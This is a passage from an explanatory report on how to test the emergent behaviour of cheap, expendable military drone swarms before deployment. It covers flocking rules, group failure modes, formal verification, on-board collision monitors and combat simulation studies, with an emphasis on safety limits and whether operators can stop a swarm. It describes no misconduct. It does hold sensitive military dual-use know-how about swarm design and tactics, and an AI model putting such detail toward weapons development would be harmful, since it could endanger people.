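# Testing the Emergent Behavior of Cheap, Expendable Drone Swarms Before Deployment

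## What a cheap drone swarm is and what a test must show

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate among themselves, so that one operator directs the group rather than each aircraft. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, lists surveillance, guarding a perimeter and overwhelming enemy air defenses among the likely military uses. Armed forces already buy small drones by the tens of thousands. Many are expendable, meaning cheap enough that the owner accepts losing them, often on the first mission. Before a commander deploys a swarm, somebody has to judge whether it will behave acceptably. Testing a single drone is not enough to judge this, because much of what a swarm does comes from drones reacting to one another.

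### Swarms, light shows and fleets

Experts disagree about how many drones make a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report answers from two to a minimum of forty. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, puts the minimum at three. For a tester, the number matters less than what determines each drone's next move.

In a light show, the pattern comes from a script. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, all commanded by an external computer. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that such a display is "true" swarming, since the drones may be unaware of each other. GAO, however, counts pre-programmed flight paths as a simple way of controlling a swarm. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) gives a checklist: several similar members, a recognizable group behavior, members that sense and act for themselves, local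 interaction, and no leader. Starlings meet every condition. The light show fails two, because its drones make no decisions of their own and somebody outside the group controls them. This difference affects testing. An engineer can search a light show's flight plan for collisions before takeoff because the plan already contains the pattern, but a swarm has no such plan.

Drones that each have their own pilot are not a swarm, however many take part in an attack. News coverage often uses the term more loosely. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* groups Iranian and Ukrainian mass drone attacks with a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aims to let one pilot steer 250 drones. *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability* (Giles, 2018), a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, cites research that puts the limit for one person's direct control at five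 or six aircraft. With more than that, the operator has to command the group instead of each drone.

A centrally planned fleet is harder to tell apart from a swarm. One computer, on the ground or in a lead drone, collects every drone's data and assigns the tasks. The fleet's behavior then depends heavily on that computer and its radio links, which makes them the obvious place for testers to look and for an enemy to strike. Real systems mix the two designs. Giles describes a US Navy air-defense network in which all members share a picture of the battle but a temporary leader selects targets. Vega and Nowzari's ban on leaders is too strict for military purposes because it would exclude many designs of this sort. Testers need to know which decisions the drones make among themselves.

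### Three rules and one weight

Emergent behavior is group behavior that arises from the drones' interactions with each other and their surroundings, without being programmed into any single drone. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) also includes the change from one group pattern to another in its definition.

The standard example is Boids, a program that Craig Reynolds developed in 1986 to simulate flocks. Each simulated bird follows three rules. It moves away from a neighbor that comes too close (separation), matches the average velocity of the neighbors it can see (alignment), and moves toward their center (cohesion). The birds form flocks even though none of these rules describes a flock. A weight can set how strongly each rule acts.

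The effect of a weight is easiest to see with two drones that follow only the alignment rule. At every step, each drone turns by a fraction *w* of the difference between the other's heading and its own. Since both turn, each step multiplies the gap between their headings by (1 − 2*w*). If they start 40 degrees apart and *w* is 0.1, the gap falls to 32 degrees, then to 25.6, and so on toward zero. At *w* = 0.5 it closes in one step. At *w* = 1 each drone takes the heading the other just left, so the pair swap headings forever. Above 1 they turn past each other's headings by more at every step, and the gap grows.

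Wind causes problems when *w* is low. If random gusts add about 10 degrees of difference between the two drones' headings at each step, the typical gap settles near 17 degrees at *w* = 0.1. At *w* = 0.01 it settles near 50 degrees, and the drones are barely flying together. Both drones execute their software correctly in all of these cases. A drone flying alone has no neighbor to align with, so solo flights can't reveal the difference.

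Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, ran a fuller version outdoors with ten small quadcopters, each reacting to two influential neighbors. They kept the weight for attraction, which holds the group together, at 0.5 and varied the weight for alignment between 0.025 and 0.4. The drones formed a loose cloud with scattered headings at low alignment weights and a school flying in the same direction at high ones. The degree of alignment fluctuated most, and the group was most sensitive to disturbance, in a narrow band between the two.

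That band appeared at different weights in simulation and outdoors, which is awkward for testers. In simulation the fluctuations peaked at alignment weights between 0.05 and 0.075, and the school had settled by 0.1. Outdoors the band ran from 0.1 to 0.2, so a weight of 0.1 put the real drones at the edge of the unsettled region. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the shift mostly to their simplified flight model. When they simulated twenty drones instead of ten, the peak moved to about twice the weight. The outdoor data are thin, and one setting did not fit the trend. Still, a result for ten drones at one weight clearly does not carry over to twenty drones at the same weight.

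Whether schooling helps depends on the mission. In work for the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Detection and Learning of Unexpected Behaviors of Systems of Dynamical Systems* (2017), Mitch Kokar, Shweta Singh and Shan Lu simulated four drones watching a marked area. They divided the area into cells and scored the group by information age, the time since a drone last looked at each cell, added up over all cells. Each drone headed for the cell that had gone longest without a look. With separation as the only flocking rule, the drones spread out and the score stayed low. When the researchers added alignment and cohesion, the drones bunched together and the score rose. In another run, with two areas to watch, all four drones left one of them unattended. These small simulations show that sensible rules can combine to produce a bad result, but not how often that would happen in a real swarm.

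### Who decides what counts

Verdoucq's team wanted aligned flight, while Kokar's team was trying to avoid it. Some definitions of emergent behavior include this dependence on the observer. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) adopts one that requires the pattern to result from local interactions without anyone programming it explicitly, and to be interesting by some measure that an observer has set.

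Vega and Nowzari argue that emergence also depends on what the observer knows. Six objects circling at equal distances, for example, could be parts of one rigid wheel or separate objects carried around by a current. They could also be robots, either simple ones that turn hard one way when they see another robot and hard the other way when they do not, or ones with a controller built to form circles. From outside, the paths can be identical. Other researchers reply that an emergent pattern is there whether or not anyone understands it.

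Testers do not have to settle this disagreement, because on either view a recording of a swarm flying well does not show what produced the behavior. Mechanisms that produce similar behavior in calm conditions can produce different behavior under disturbance. Testers therefore need access to the software and flight logs, and the trial needs to include disturbances.

The observer's choice must also be written into the requirement, because "The swarm shall stay coordinated" can't be tested until someone picks a measure, a threshold and a period of time. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) identifies this as an open problem, since engineers can specify a single robot by conventional means but lack comparable methods for the group. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a usable requirement for ground robots that store coats at a public event. Fewer than 10% of the robots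 may be stationary outside the delivery site at a given time, and "stationary" means no movement for more than 10 seconds. The numbers are specific to a cloakroom, but the same form would suit drones. It also covers behavior that nobody predicted, because a stalled swarm breaks the limit regardless of the cause.

### How a group fails when its members work

A coordination failure is a failure of the group that can occur although every drone works as designed. The main types are these:

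- Blocking: some drones occupy space that others need to get through.
- Deadlock: each drone waits for another to move first, and none moves.
- Splitting: the group breaks into parts that no longer coordinate with each other.
- Convergence on one point: too many drones pick the same place, so they crowd each other and leave other places uncovered.
- Spread of a false reading: one drone's error passes from neighbor to neighbor until the whole group acts on it.
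- A faulty drone holding back the rest: one drone slows down but keeps transmitting, and the others stay with it.

A false reading or a weak motor begins as a defect in one drone, but the larger harm comes from healthy drones responding to it exactly as their rules prescribe. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a chain from a failure in one robot, through its neighborhood, to a hazard for the whole swarm, and caution that real sequences are hard to separate into distinct events and causes. The types also overlap. The Air Force Research Laboratory work lists "thrashing", in which drones shuttle between sites because of competing requests. This could look like convergence or deadlock depending on when someone checks.

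### What low cost changes

Swarm drones are cheap partly by design. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Swarming and Counterswarming*, spreading autonomy across the swarm makes each unit simpler and cheaper. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes the typical swarm member as "relatively incapable or inefficient" and reports earlier work that attributed the robustness of swarms to simple robots working in parallel, with many spares. Spares help when drones fail independently, but much less when every drone carries the same faulty software or loses the same navigation signal.

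Low cost makes the evidence harder to gather. Cheap motors, compasses and batteries vary from one unit to the next, and a maker under price pressure may switch suppliers in the middle of a production run, so drones that are identical in a mathematical model are only roughly alike in practice. Weak sensors and radios add errors and delays, which affect the group much as the gusts did in the two-drone example. Software causes the most trouble because developers can send out a new version in an afternoon, and near a transition like the one Verdoucq's team found, a small change to one weight changes how the group behaves. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested and can go out of date quickly. The 2018 survey also reports that programmers often develop swarm software by trial and error.

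Because the drones are expendable, testers can cut a motor in mid-flight, let drones collide over an empty range, or fly the whole group until the batteries die. Few test programs would do that with a large and expensive aircraft. Expendability can also make test data harder to recover. Giles notes that missions with expendable drones leave out the return and post-flight phases. Any data a drone has not transmitted by the end of its flight may be lost, so a test version may need recorders that the combat version lacks.

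The owner of an expendable swarm accepts losing individual drones, but not losing the whole swarm to one fault, and still less harming the people below.

### Four questions for a tester

Demonstrations usually address whether the swarm does its task. Answering this requires a score for the group, such as information age, and a range of conditions over which the score has to hold. Those conditions should include different swarm sizes, because of what the flocking experiments showed.

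Completing the task is weak evidence that a swarm stays within its limits. A swarm could search an area perfectly and still stray over a village on the way. Limits cover boundaries, the distance between aircraft and speed near people, among other things, and a single violation may matter more than a good average. Abeywickrama's team set speed limits according to who is nearby, allowing 0.5 meters per second within two meters of a trained worker and 0.25 meters per second within three meters of a member of the public.

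A test must show that the swarm fails safely. Some drones will fail in any large group, so a requirement that covers only fault-free flight is of little use. Abeywickrama and colleagues write separate requirements for faultless operation, for gradual decline as faults build up, and for the worst case. Under one of them, when 10% of the robots lose all communication, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%. Failing safely is harder for aircraft, because a drone cannot stop and stay where it is. It has to land, return or keep flying, and an action that is safe for one drone may be dangerous when fifty do it at once.

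A test must show whether a person can stop the swarm. If one operator can directly control only five or six drones, that operator cannot take over a swarm of fifty by hand. Giles describes how a Naval Postgraduate School team that flew fifty drones divided the work between a swarm commander, who ordered the behavior of the group, and a health monitor, who separated out any drone that was not behaving correctly. A test of this arrangement has to include human operators with realistic workloads and delays. Being able to stop the swarm also conflicts with another design goal, because buyers want a swarm that carries on when it loses its radio link, and a stop command usually travels over that link.

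Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification meets the real need. Kokar's four bunched-up drones would pass verification against a specification that called for flocking, but they would fail validation because the mission required them to stay apart.

Military programs also distinguish between developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, the builder and the program office look for faults and measure performance while they can still change the design, often with engineers at the controls. In operational testing, ordinary service members use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, to find out whether it is effective and whether a unit can keep it working. Uncrewed systems have a poor record in operational testing, according to Giles, and most of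 those systems were aircraft that flew alone.

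## Mathematical proofs, before flight and during it

Before a swarm flies, engineers can build a mathematical model of the drones and prove that they never do some forbidden thing in the model. Engineers can also move part of the proof on board, so that each drone repeatedly calculates where it might be in the next few seconds and stops if another drone might be there too. Proofs made before flight have so far covered either a handful of robots or very simplified ones. The on-board method has worked outdoors with eight drones, but its guarantee depends on radio messages that often fail to arrive.

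### Searching every state

Model checking automatically searches all the states of a model to see whether a stated property always holds. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, by Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, applies it to the alpha algorithm, a simple rule for keeping a group of robots together by radio. A robot moves straight ahead by default. If the number of neighbors in radio range drops below a threshold (the "alpha"), the robot turns around. Once it has rejoined the swarm, it turns in a random direction, which keeps the robots from bunching together.

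A computer can't search a continuous floor, so the team replaced it with a small grid, for example five squares by five. They joined the opposite edges, so a robot leaving on the right reappears on the left. Robots could face in four directions and detect others one square away. The team then wrote the property as a logical formula: whatever has happened so far, every robot will at some later time be connected to the swarm. The model checker follows every possible sequence of moves, whereas a simulation follows only one per run and can miss a failure even after a thousand runs. If a sequence breaks the property, the program prints it as a counterexample. An engineer can then read through it step by step and decide whether the algorithm is wrong or the model is too crude.

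Proofs are difficult because the number of states grows rapidly with the number of robots. On that grid, a robot has 25 positions, 4 headings and 2 modes (moving normally or trying to get back to the swarm), which makes 200 combinations. Two robots have 40,000 combinations, three have 8 million, and ten have about 10²³. Many of these never occur, but proofs are still practical only for small numbers of robots. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) checked the alpha algorithm in 15 seconds for three robots and 197 seconds for five, but the program ran out of time with seven. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* gives a limit of fewer than four robots for models that stay close to the robots' real control software.

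One way around this is to count the robots in each state instead of tracking them individually. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher modeled robots that search for food and carry it to a nest. Their model records only how many robots are in each of five states: searching, grabbing, depositing, heading home and resting. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food, the model moves two of them to grabbing. A hundred robots tracked individually have about 10⁷⁰ combinations of states, but there are only about 4.6 million ways to divide the total among the five states. This let Konur and colleagues check swarms of 100 to 500 robots. They verified, for instance, that if a swarm started with 2 million units of energy, its energy would never fall below 1.9 million during the run, even as food became scarcer.

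A model that only counts robots leaves out their positions, so it can't show blocking or convergence on one point. It also averages out chance variation. In reality, those 20 searching robots might find two items of food, or five, or (about one time in eight) none. Konur and colleagues also left out collision avoidance.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt kept some of the geometry and applied the method to aircraft. Their swarm of small fixed-wing drones spreads out from a base, following rules borrowed from army ants, until it finds a person on the ground and can relay that person's radio signals. In the model, the drones move between points 100 meters apart. Even with this simplification and a computer with 196 gigabytes of memory, the team could exhaustively check swarms of only up to seven drones. For larger swarms, they sampled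 runs of the model, which gives statistical estimates much as a simulation does. The results matched an earlier simulation study fairly closely on how often the swarm found the person within 30 minutes.

The model assumes that drones never collide, because they fly at different altitudes. In the earlier simulations, 2.6% of the 7,500 drones flown over 500 trials did collide, which is roughly one collision for every five trials if they collided in pairs. Gainer and colleagues state the assumption, and it probably does little harm to their estimates of search time. But someone who heard only that the swarm had been "formally verified" could easily think that its drones had been proven not to collide.

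A proof shows only that a model of the swarm has a specified property. If the model has no wind, the proof holds only for a swarm in still air. The proof also doesn't rule out the swarm straying over a village unless someone included that requirement in the property.

### The cloakroom swarm

A team can measure how well a model matches real robots. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does this for the cloakroom swarm that supplied the previous section's rule about stationary robots, comparing a formal model with two simulators and a physical trial of the same task. In a room 3.7 meters square, five robots, each 25 centimeters across, pick up three coat carriers and take them to one wall. No robot may ever enter the red zone that protects a fire exit in one corner, and the amber zone around it may hold one robot at most. The robots move at random, and nothing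 in the room steers them away from the exit.

The formal model counts the robots in each of six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and an avoidance state for each of those three. The team got the model's numbers by averaging the results of 200-second simulation runs, 1,000 in a simple simulator and 10 in a detailed one with realistic physics. They then checked about 55 properties with a standard model checker. After that, they ran five trials with real robots, using cameras to track each robot's position.

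Every method agreed that the swarm breaks the fire-exit rule. In the model based on the simple simulator, the counterexample had a robot in the red zone by the eleventh time step. The methods disagreed about how bad the problem was. These are the average times, in seconds out of 200, for the detailed simulator and the real robots:

| Situation | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 | 73 |
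| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 | 44 |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 | 80 |

The simple simulator was even further off. The model built from its data had a robot in the red zone in only 14 of 200 time steps. Some of the gap may be chance, because there were only five real trials, the robots move at random, and the cameras lost sight of robots for part of the time (position data covered 79% to 90% of each recording). Still, the real robots did worse than the detailed simulator on all three measures.

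The agreement between the formal model and the simulators is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's numbers came from the simulators. The model based on the detailed simulator has a robot in the red zone in 46 of its 200 steps, and the simulator gave 46 seconds. A mistake in the simulator would have carried over into the model, and only tests on the real robots could have shown that the model and simulators were wrong. The rule was also badly broken, which made the result easier to establish, since a single intrusion is enough to show a violation. If every method had reported a clear fire exit, five trials of 200 seconds would have been weak evidence that it always stays clear.

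The formal work revealed two problems that a count of intrusions would have missed. Robots spent more time avoiding each other than doing their job, which could leave a swarm constantly moving but getting little done. The verification engineers also noticed that the simple simulator had no drop-off state, so robots went straight from picking up one carrier to searching for another. The designers then added a drop-off state.

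### Proofs for any number of robots

A commander often won't know how many drones are still flying halfway through a mission, especially when the drones are expendable. Writing a separate proof for every possible number isn't feasible, but Kouvaros and Lomuscio found a way to cover all of them at once for some swarms.

One verification program models one or a few robots exactly and merges the rest into a single abstract robot. For the merged robots, the model records whether each state contains any robots, but not how many. The model is therefore the same size whether it represents three other robots or three thousand, and it includes everything that any number of them could do. A property that holds in this model holds for every larger swarm. If the property fails, the result is inconclusive, because the merged robot can also do things that no real group could. The program then looks for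 a cutoff, a swarm size beyond which adding robots doesn't change the answer, and checks the sizes up to it in the ordinary way.

For the alpha algorithm on a five-by-five grid, the program took about nine minutes to find the cutoff, which was three robots. The connection property held with two robots but failed with three, so it fails for every larger swarm. In the counterexample, the swarm splits even though all three robots follow their rules perfectly. Two robots set off east together, stay in contact and keep going. The third sets off west, loses contact, turns around and follows them east at the same speed, always out of range.

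The assumptions are strict. All robots behave identically and move in step, the grid is finite with joined edges, and there is no collision avoidance, so any number of robots can share a square. "Any size" therefore means any number of robots in the same 25 squares. A thousand robots would average forty to a square, so the result gives little information about a thousand real drones. The search for a cutoff may also never finish, since some swarms have none.

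*Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, a second paper from the same year by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, deals with behavior that appears only once a swarm is large enough. For a given property, their procedure always finishes, and it calculates a swarm size from which the property either always holds or always fails. They applied it to the beta algorithm, a more elaborate relative of alpha, to check whether the robots eventually form one permanently connected cluster. The calculated size was 16, and the property failed for swarms of 16 or more robots. The last step is an ordinary model check of 16 robots, for which they report no running time. Their other program had failed at seven robots, although on a different algorithm.

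Another approach avoids global states. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation* (2018) gives a method for designing the rules that each robot follows in response to its immediate surroundings, and a procedure for proving that robots with those rules never collide, stay together as a swarm, and eventually form the intended pattern. The proof covers unsynchronized swarms of any size, starting from any arrangement in unlimited space, but it assumes that the robots move in discrete steps. The designer also has to choose the rules with the proof in mind, so the method is of little help to a buyer with a finished product. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, have since extended proofs for any number of agents to agents that contain neural networks. Drones that recognize objects by camera would need a method of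 this kind.

### A robot that half fails

Proofs that treat every robot as identical are hard to apply to cheap hardware, because it breaks. The usual reply is that a swarm has spare robots. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested this claim by disabling members of a swarm of ten small wheeled robots.

The swarm's task was to move toward an infrared beacon. No single robot could tell where the beacon was. Each could sense only whether the beacon's light reached it or was blocked by another robot. Robots in the light kept slightly more distance from their neighbors than robots in the shade, and this difference pushed the whole group toward the beacon. The effect required at least five robots.

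A robot that failed completely delayed the others only slightly. They took 387 seconds on average to leave it behind, compared with an estimated 328 if it had not slowed them at all. A robot whose motors had failed but whose signals still worked caused a much longer delay. The others kept treating it as a member of the group and took 879 seconds to get away. With two such robots, the swarm failed to reach the beacon in four runs out of ten.

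Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated what would happen in larger swarms. They assumed that a swarm keeps working as long as at least 90% of its robots do. They also calculated that the time needed to escape from a failed robot grows in proportion to the number of robots, because a larger swarm of this type is wider and slower. In the ten-robot trials, escape took about 88 seconds for each robot in the swarm, so a swarm of 40 would need 59 minutes. If robots run for eight hours on average before failing, each has about an 11.5% chance of failing in that time. The expected number of failures is therefore 4.6, but the swarm can tolerate only four. The model's estimate of reliability is 0.5 for this swarm and about 0.96 for a swarm of ten, so on these numbers adding robots makes the swarm less reliable.

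It is doubtful how far this applies to drones. The experiment used no more than ten robots, the model treats every failure as the worst kind, and the eight-hour figure comes from a study of 13 robots of other makes. The result depends most on the swarm slowing down as it grows. If a larger swarm were wider but flew just as fast, the escape time would grow only with the square root of its size, and the same formula would give a swarm of 40 a reliability of about 0.9. A quadcopter with dead motors also falls, so the nearest equivalent to a robot with dead motors is a drone that hovers or flies slowly while still broadcasting its position.

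The experiment is harder to dismiss than the extrapolation. It shows that a crippled robot that still sends signals can do more damage than a dead one, which a test program would miss if it simulated failures only by switching drones off. More reliable parts would help, but makers of expendable drones are under pressure to use cheaper, less reliable ones. In the model, tripling the time between failures to 24 hours raises the size of the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70. Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that robots need some way to detect failed neighbors and respond to them. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) starts from the same finding and proposes predicting faults.

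### Checking during flight

Runtime assurance uses an on-board monitor that checks safety during flight and switches to a simple safe action when a limit is near. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes this as a complicated main system supervised by a simpler, predictable one. The monitor uses the drone's speed and how far it could get, and needs no model of the flocking rules. A new version of the flocking software would invalidate earlier test results, but it doesn't automatically invalidate the monitor. However, the monitor guarantees much less. It might keep drones apart, but it doesn't ensure that they complete the mission.

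Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, built a monitor that prevents collisions between members of a swarm and installed it on eight quadcopters. Each carried a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, and a low-power radio. Every half second, each drone goes through these steps:

1. It computes its reachable set, meaning all the positions and speeds it could have within the next four seconds. The drone starts from its estimated position and velocity, adds a margin for satellite-navigation error, and projects forward. The result is a box in space. A drone flying at 10 meters per second gets a box more than 40 meters long, while a hovering drone's box is not much bigger than the position error. The first box is deliberately too large. The program then repeats the calculation in finer time steps, which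 shrinks the box, for as long as its time budget of 5 milliseconds allows.
2. It broadcasts the box to the other drones, along with the time at which it made the calculation.
3. When a box arrives from another drone, it checks that the four seconds have not already run out, and then tests whether the two boxes overlap. Boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap in all three directions, so the test takes less than a millisecond.
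4. If they overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

If two boxes don't overlap, the two drones cannot collide before the received box expires, as long as the motion model and error margins are right. The check is simple enough for a small computer because it doesn't depend on why the drones are moving as they are.

For the outdoor trials, the team had the drones track a target on the ground over an area of 7,800 square meters. Then the ground station ordered all of them to the same point at the same altitude, as a faulty swarm controller might. The monitor detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened, and the drones stopped in time. (The paper's abstract uses the figure of 140 for individual drone flights, and its results section for attempted collisions. What such a run of successes proves statistically depends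 partly on which it was.)

The first flights also exposed a fault in the monitor. Its calculation was supposed to stop after 5 milliseconds but took up to 16. The program started another round of refinement whenever any time remained, without checking whether the round could finish in time. The team measured how long each round took and had the program predict the length of the next one, which cut the worst case to 5.3 milliseconds. The fault made the boxes late but not incorrect, so a proof of their correctness would not have caught it.

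### Where the guarantee is thin

The motion model assumes that a drone keeps its current velocity. A drone that accelerates at 3 meters per second squared strays about 0.4 meters from its predicted position in half a second, which is within the error margins. After two seconds it is 6 meters off, which exceeds them. The error stays small as long as new boxes arrive every half second.

The boxes can also overlap when there is no danger. Suppose two drones fly in a line at 10 meters per second, 20 meters apart. The rear drone's box reaches 40 meters ahead, which covers the front drone's current position, so the monitor would trigger braking even though the gap between the drones never closes. This problem did not come up in the trials because the drones were moving slowly before the order to converge, but it would for a swarm that has to travel fast in close formation.

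Braking suits quadcopters, which can hover until their batteries run low, but fixed-wing drones can't hover and would need a different safe action. If every drone in a swarm stops and waits for permission to move, the swarm is safe but deadlocked. Phillips and colleagues suggest having the drones plan new routes around each other as a later improvement.

The team calculated how many incoming boxes one drone could check in half a second and arrived at a maximum swarm size of 3,968 drones. The timings printed in the paper give maximums of about 3,400 from the first round of flights and about 630 from the second. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the radio network would fail long before a swarm reached any of these sizes. At two messages per second each, eight drones send 16 messages per second, and 3,968 drones would send nearly 8,000 over the same kind of shared channel. Phillips and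 colleagues say that the network sets the real limit, which nobody has measured.

Even with eight drones, about 40% of the messages never arrived. Phillips and colleagues argue that the monitor can tolerate this loss because a drone gets several chances to receive a warning. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

That multiplication is valid only if each loss is independent of the one before, and radio losses often come in runs. A drone may turn so that its own frame blocks the antenna, or several drones may keep transmitting over each other. Deliberate jamming would also cause runs of losses. If, for illustration, 40% of messages are still lost overall but each loss makes the next one 90% likely, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 26%. A silence then lasts ten messages on average, or five seconds,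 which is longer than the four seconds that the boxes cover. The team's flight logs could show how the losses were distributed, but the paper gives only the 40% average, which is consistent with both independent losses and runs.

The timing of the messages also leaves little time to brake. Sending five messages half a second apart takes two seconds. If each takes another half second to arrive, the fifth arrives 1.5 seconds before the collision, and stopping from 10 meters per second in that time means braking at about two-thirds of the force of gravity. In the second round of flights, the slowest messages took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds to arrive. With a delay of 2.8 seconds, the fifth message would arrive after the crash. The paper's formula for choosing the interval between messages overstates the margin because it adds the transmission delay to the four seconds available instead of subtracting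 it. Even with the sign corrected, the formula allows the fifth message to arrive at the moment of impact, with no time left to brake. The half-second interval that the team flew with is safer than the formula requires, and the average warning of 3.2 seconds suggests that one of the first messages usually got through.

A drone that receives no messages keeps flying, because its monitor can't detect an overlap without them. A more cautious monitor could brake whenever a message is missing. But with four messages in ten missing, a swarm that braked at every gap would hardly move, so the designer has to choose how long a gap to tolerate, and needs data on how long gaps last. The team's simulator could not have provided that data, because it delivered every message without loss or delay.

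## Simulation experiments

A simulation can use a much more detailed model than model checking can, with hills, buildings, weak radios, an enemy and dozens of drones. But testers can run only a tiny share of the possible scenarios, so the value of an experiment depends heavily on which ones they choose. Some testers choose scenarios that show which design does best on average, while others look for a scenario in which a design fails.

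### Rules, time steps and chance

In an agent-based simulation, each drone is a small program with a position, a speed, a battery level and a set of rules. The simulator advances time in short steps. At each step, it works out what each drone can sense and which messages that drone receives, applies the drone's rules to choose an action, and updates its position. Random numbers determine the outcome of uncertain events, such as whether a camera detects a vehicle. As in Boids, the program does not specify the group's behavior.

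Two runs with the same settings can end differently because their random numbers differ. If the simulator saves the random seed, testers can replay a run exactly, which they can never do with a field trial.

In *UAV Swarm Tactics*, Gaertner (2013) simulated air combat between two swarms of 50 drones, each with a valuable target to protect. Each swarm had a weight that set how strongly it preferred attacking the other side's target to defending its own. Gaertner varied 12 factors, including the starting positions and the number of drones that could go after the same opponent, and ran each combination ten times. The two weights had the most influence on which swarm won.

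Gaertner also built a second model that leaves out the geometry. It represents a battle as a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next, first for a duel between two drones and then for the whole fight. The two models gave similar results, and programs this different are unlikely to contain the same coding mistake. But both use Gaertner's assumptions about how drones fight, so their agreement is weak evidence that real drones would fight that way.

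### Varying many factors at once

Changing one factor while holding the rest steady works badly in swarm experiments because the factors interact. *Simulation Experimentation of Swarms* (Jablonski, Mezzacappa and colleagues, 2024), a study from the US Army's Armaments Center, simulated drones searching a city for earthquake survivors. With 10 drones, raising the radio range from 50 to 350 meters shortened the search by about 20 minutes. With 50 drones, the same change saved about 5 minutes. A tester who varied the range only with 10 drones would overestimate its benefit to a swarm of 50 by a factor of about four.

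Simulating every combination of factor settings takes too long. Gulosh (2018) calculates in *Employment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Drone Swarms to Enhance Ground Combat* that eight factors with five settings each make 390,625 combinations. At ten minutes per simulated battle, running each combination once would take a laptop 7.4 years.

A designed experiment uses a small set of combinations that still lets the analyst separate the effects of the factors. Gulosh used a Latin hypercube. In its basic form, this design divides each factor's range into as many steps as there are combinations and uses each step once, so 65 combinations test 65 different values of each factor. An algorithm then pairs the values so that no two factors rise and fall together. If the large swarms always had the good cameras, nobody could tell whether size or cameras had helped. In Gulosh's design,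 the correlation between any two factors stayed below 0.04.

### Thirty thousand infantry battles

Gulosh, a US Marine Corps major, based the scenario on a mission in Afghanistan. A company of 174 Marines has two and a half hours to clear farmland and a village held by fighters with roadside bombs. Drones look for the fighters, and a support team directs mortar and artillery fire at those the drones find.

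The baseline company has only a Raven, the hand-launched drone that such companies already use. Gulosh compared it with two swarms, both made up of "seeker" drones that spot possible fighters and "verification" drones that confirm them. The "emergent" swarm flies as one flock. The "hierarchical" swarm splits into two groups, one for the farmland and one for the village. For each swarm, Gulosh varied seven factors:

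- the number of verification drones (1 to 5)
- the number of seekers for each of them (1 to 5)
- the average time a seeker takes between detections (10 to 300 seconds)
- the probability that a verification drone classifies a contact (10% to 90%)
- the spacing between seekers (10 to 300 meters)
- the spacing between verification drones (10 to 300 meters)
- the delay before the support team receives a report (30 to 300 seconds)

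Each swarm fought 100 battles at each of 129 combinations, and the Raven company fought 100 at each of 65. That makes 32,300 battles, which the thesis rounds to 30,000.

On average, both swarms let the company engage about twice as many enemy fighters as the Raven did. With the best settings, the hierarchical swarm cut Marine casualties by up to half. It also needed only 48 drones over the whole battle, compared with 60 for the best emergent swarm. But the Raven found the first enemy fighter twice as fast as the emergent swarm and three times as fast as the hierarchical one, because coordination between seekers and verification drones took time. Judged only by the time to the first sighting, the swarms would have looked worse than the Raven.

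The repeats were necessary because chance strongly affected the results. In one set of 100 battles with identical settings, the Marines took 27 or 28 casualties on average, but casualties in single battles ranged from about 15 to 40.

The halved casualties are the most striking result but one of the least certain, because Gulosh looked for the cause and didn't find it. Artillery and mortars killed only about one more enemy fighter per battle with the hierarchical swarm than with the emergent one. The drop in casualties could be a real benefit of splitting the swarm or a quirk of the software. The software also couldn't send a group of drones to investigate a new sighting during the battle, an ability Gulosh considers especially important for swarms.

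The comparison with the Raven is also imperfect because the Raven experiment varied the Marines' walking speed and accuracy, while the swarm experiments varied only the swarm. None of the seven swarm factors represented drone failures, lost radio links or enemy countermeasures. Gulosh warns that the programs "cannot be considered validated".

### The Army's search for survivors

Jablonski and colleagues divide a swarm experiment into five phases, called plan, design, execute, analyze and assimilate. In the planning phase, they chose the outcome to measure (the time to find 90% of 919 survivors) and the factors to vary, which were the number of drones (10 to 50), the radio range (50 to 800 meters) and the mix of three roles. "Social" searchers stay fairly close together, "anti-social" searchers spread out, and relays position themselves to keep the others connected.

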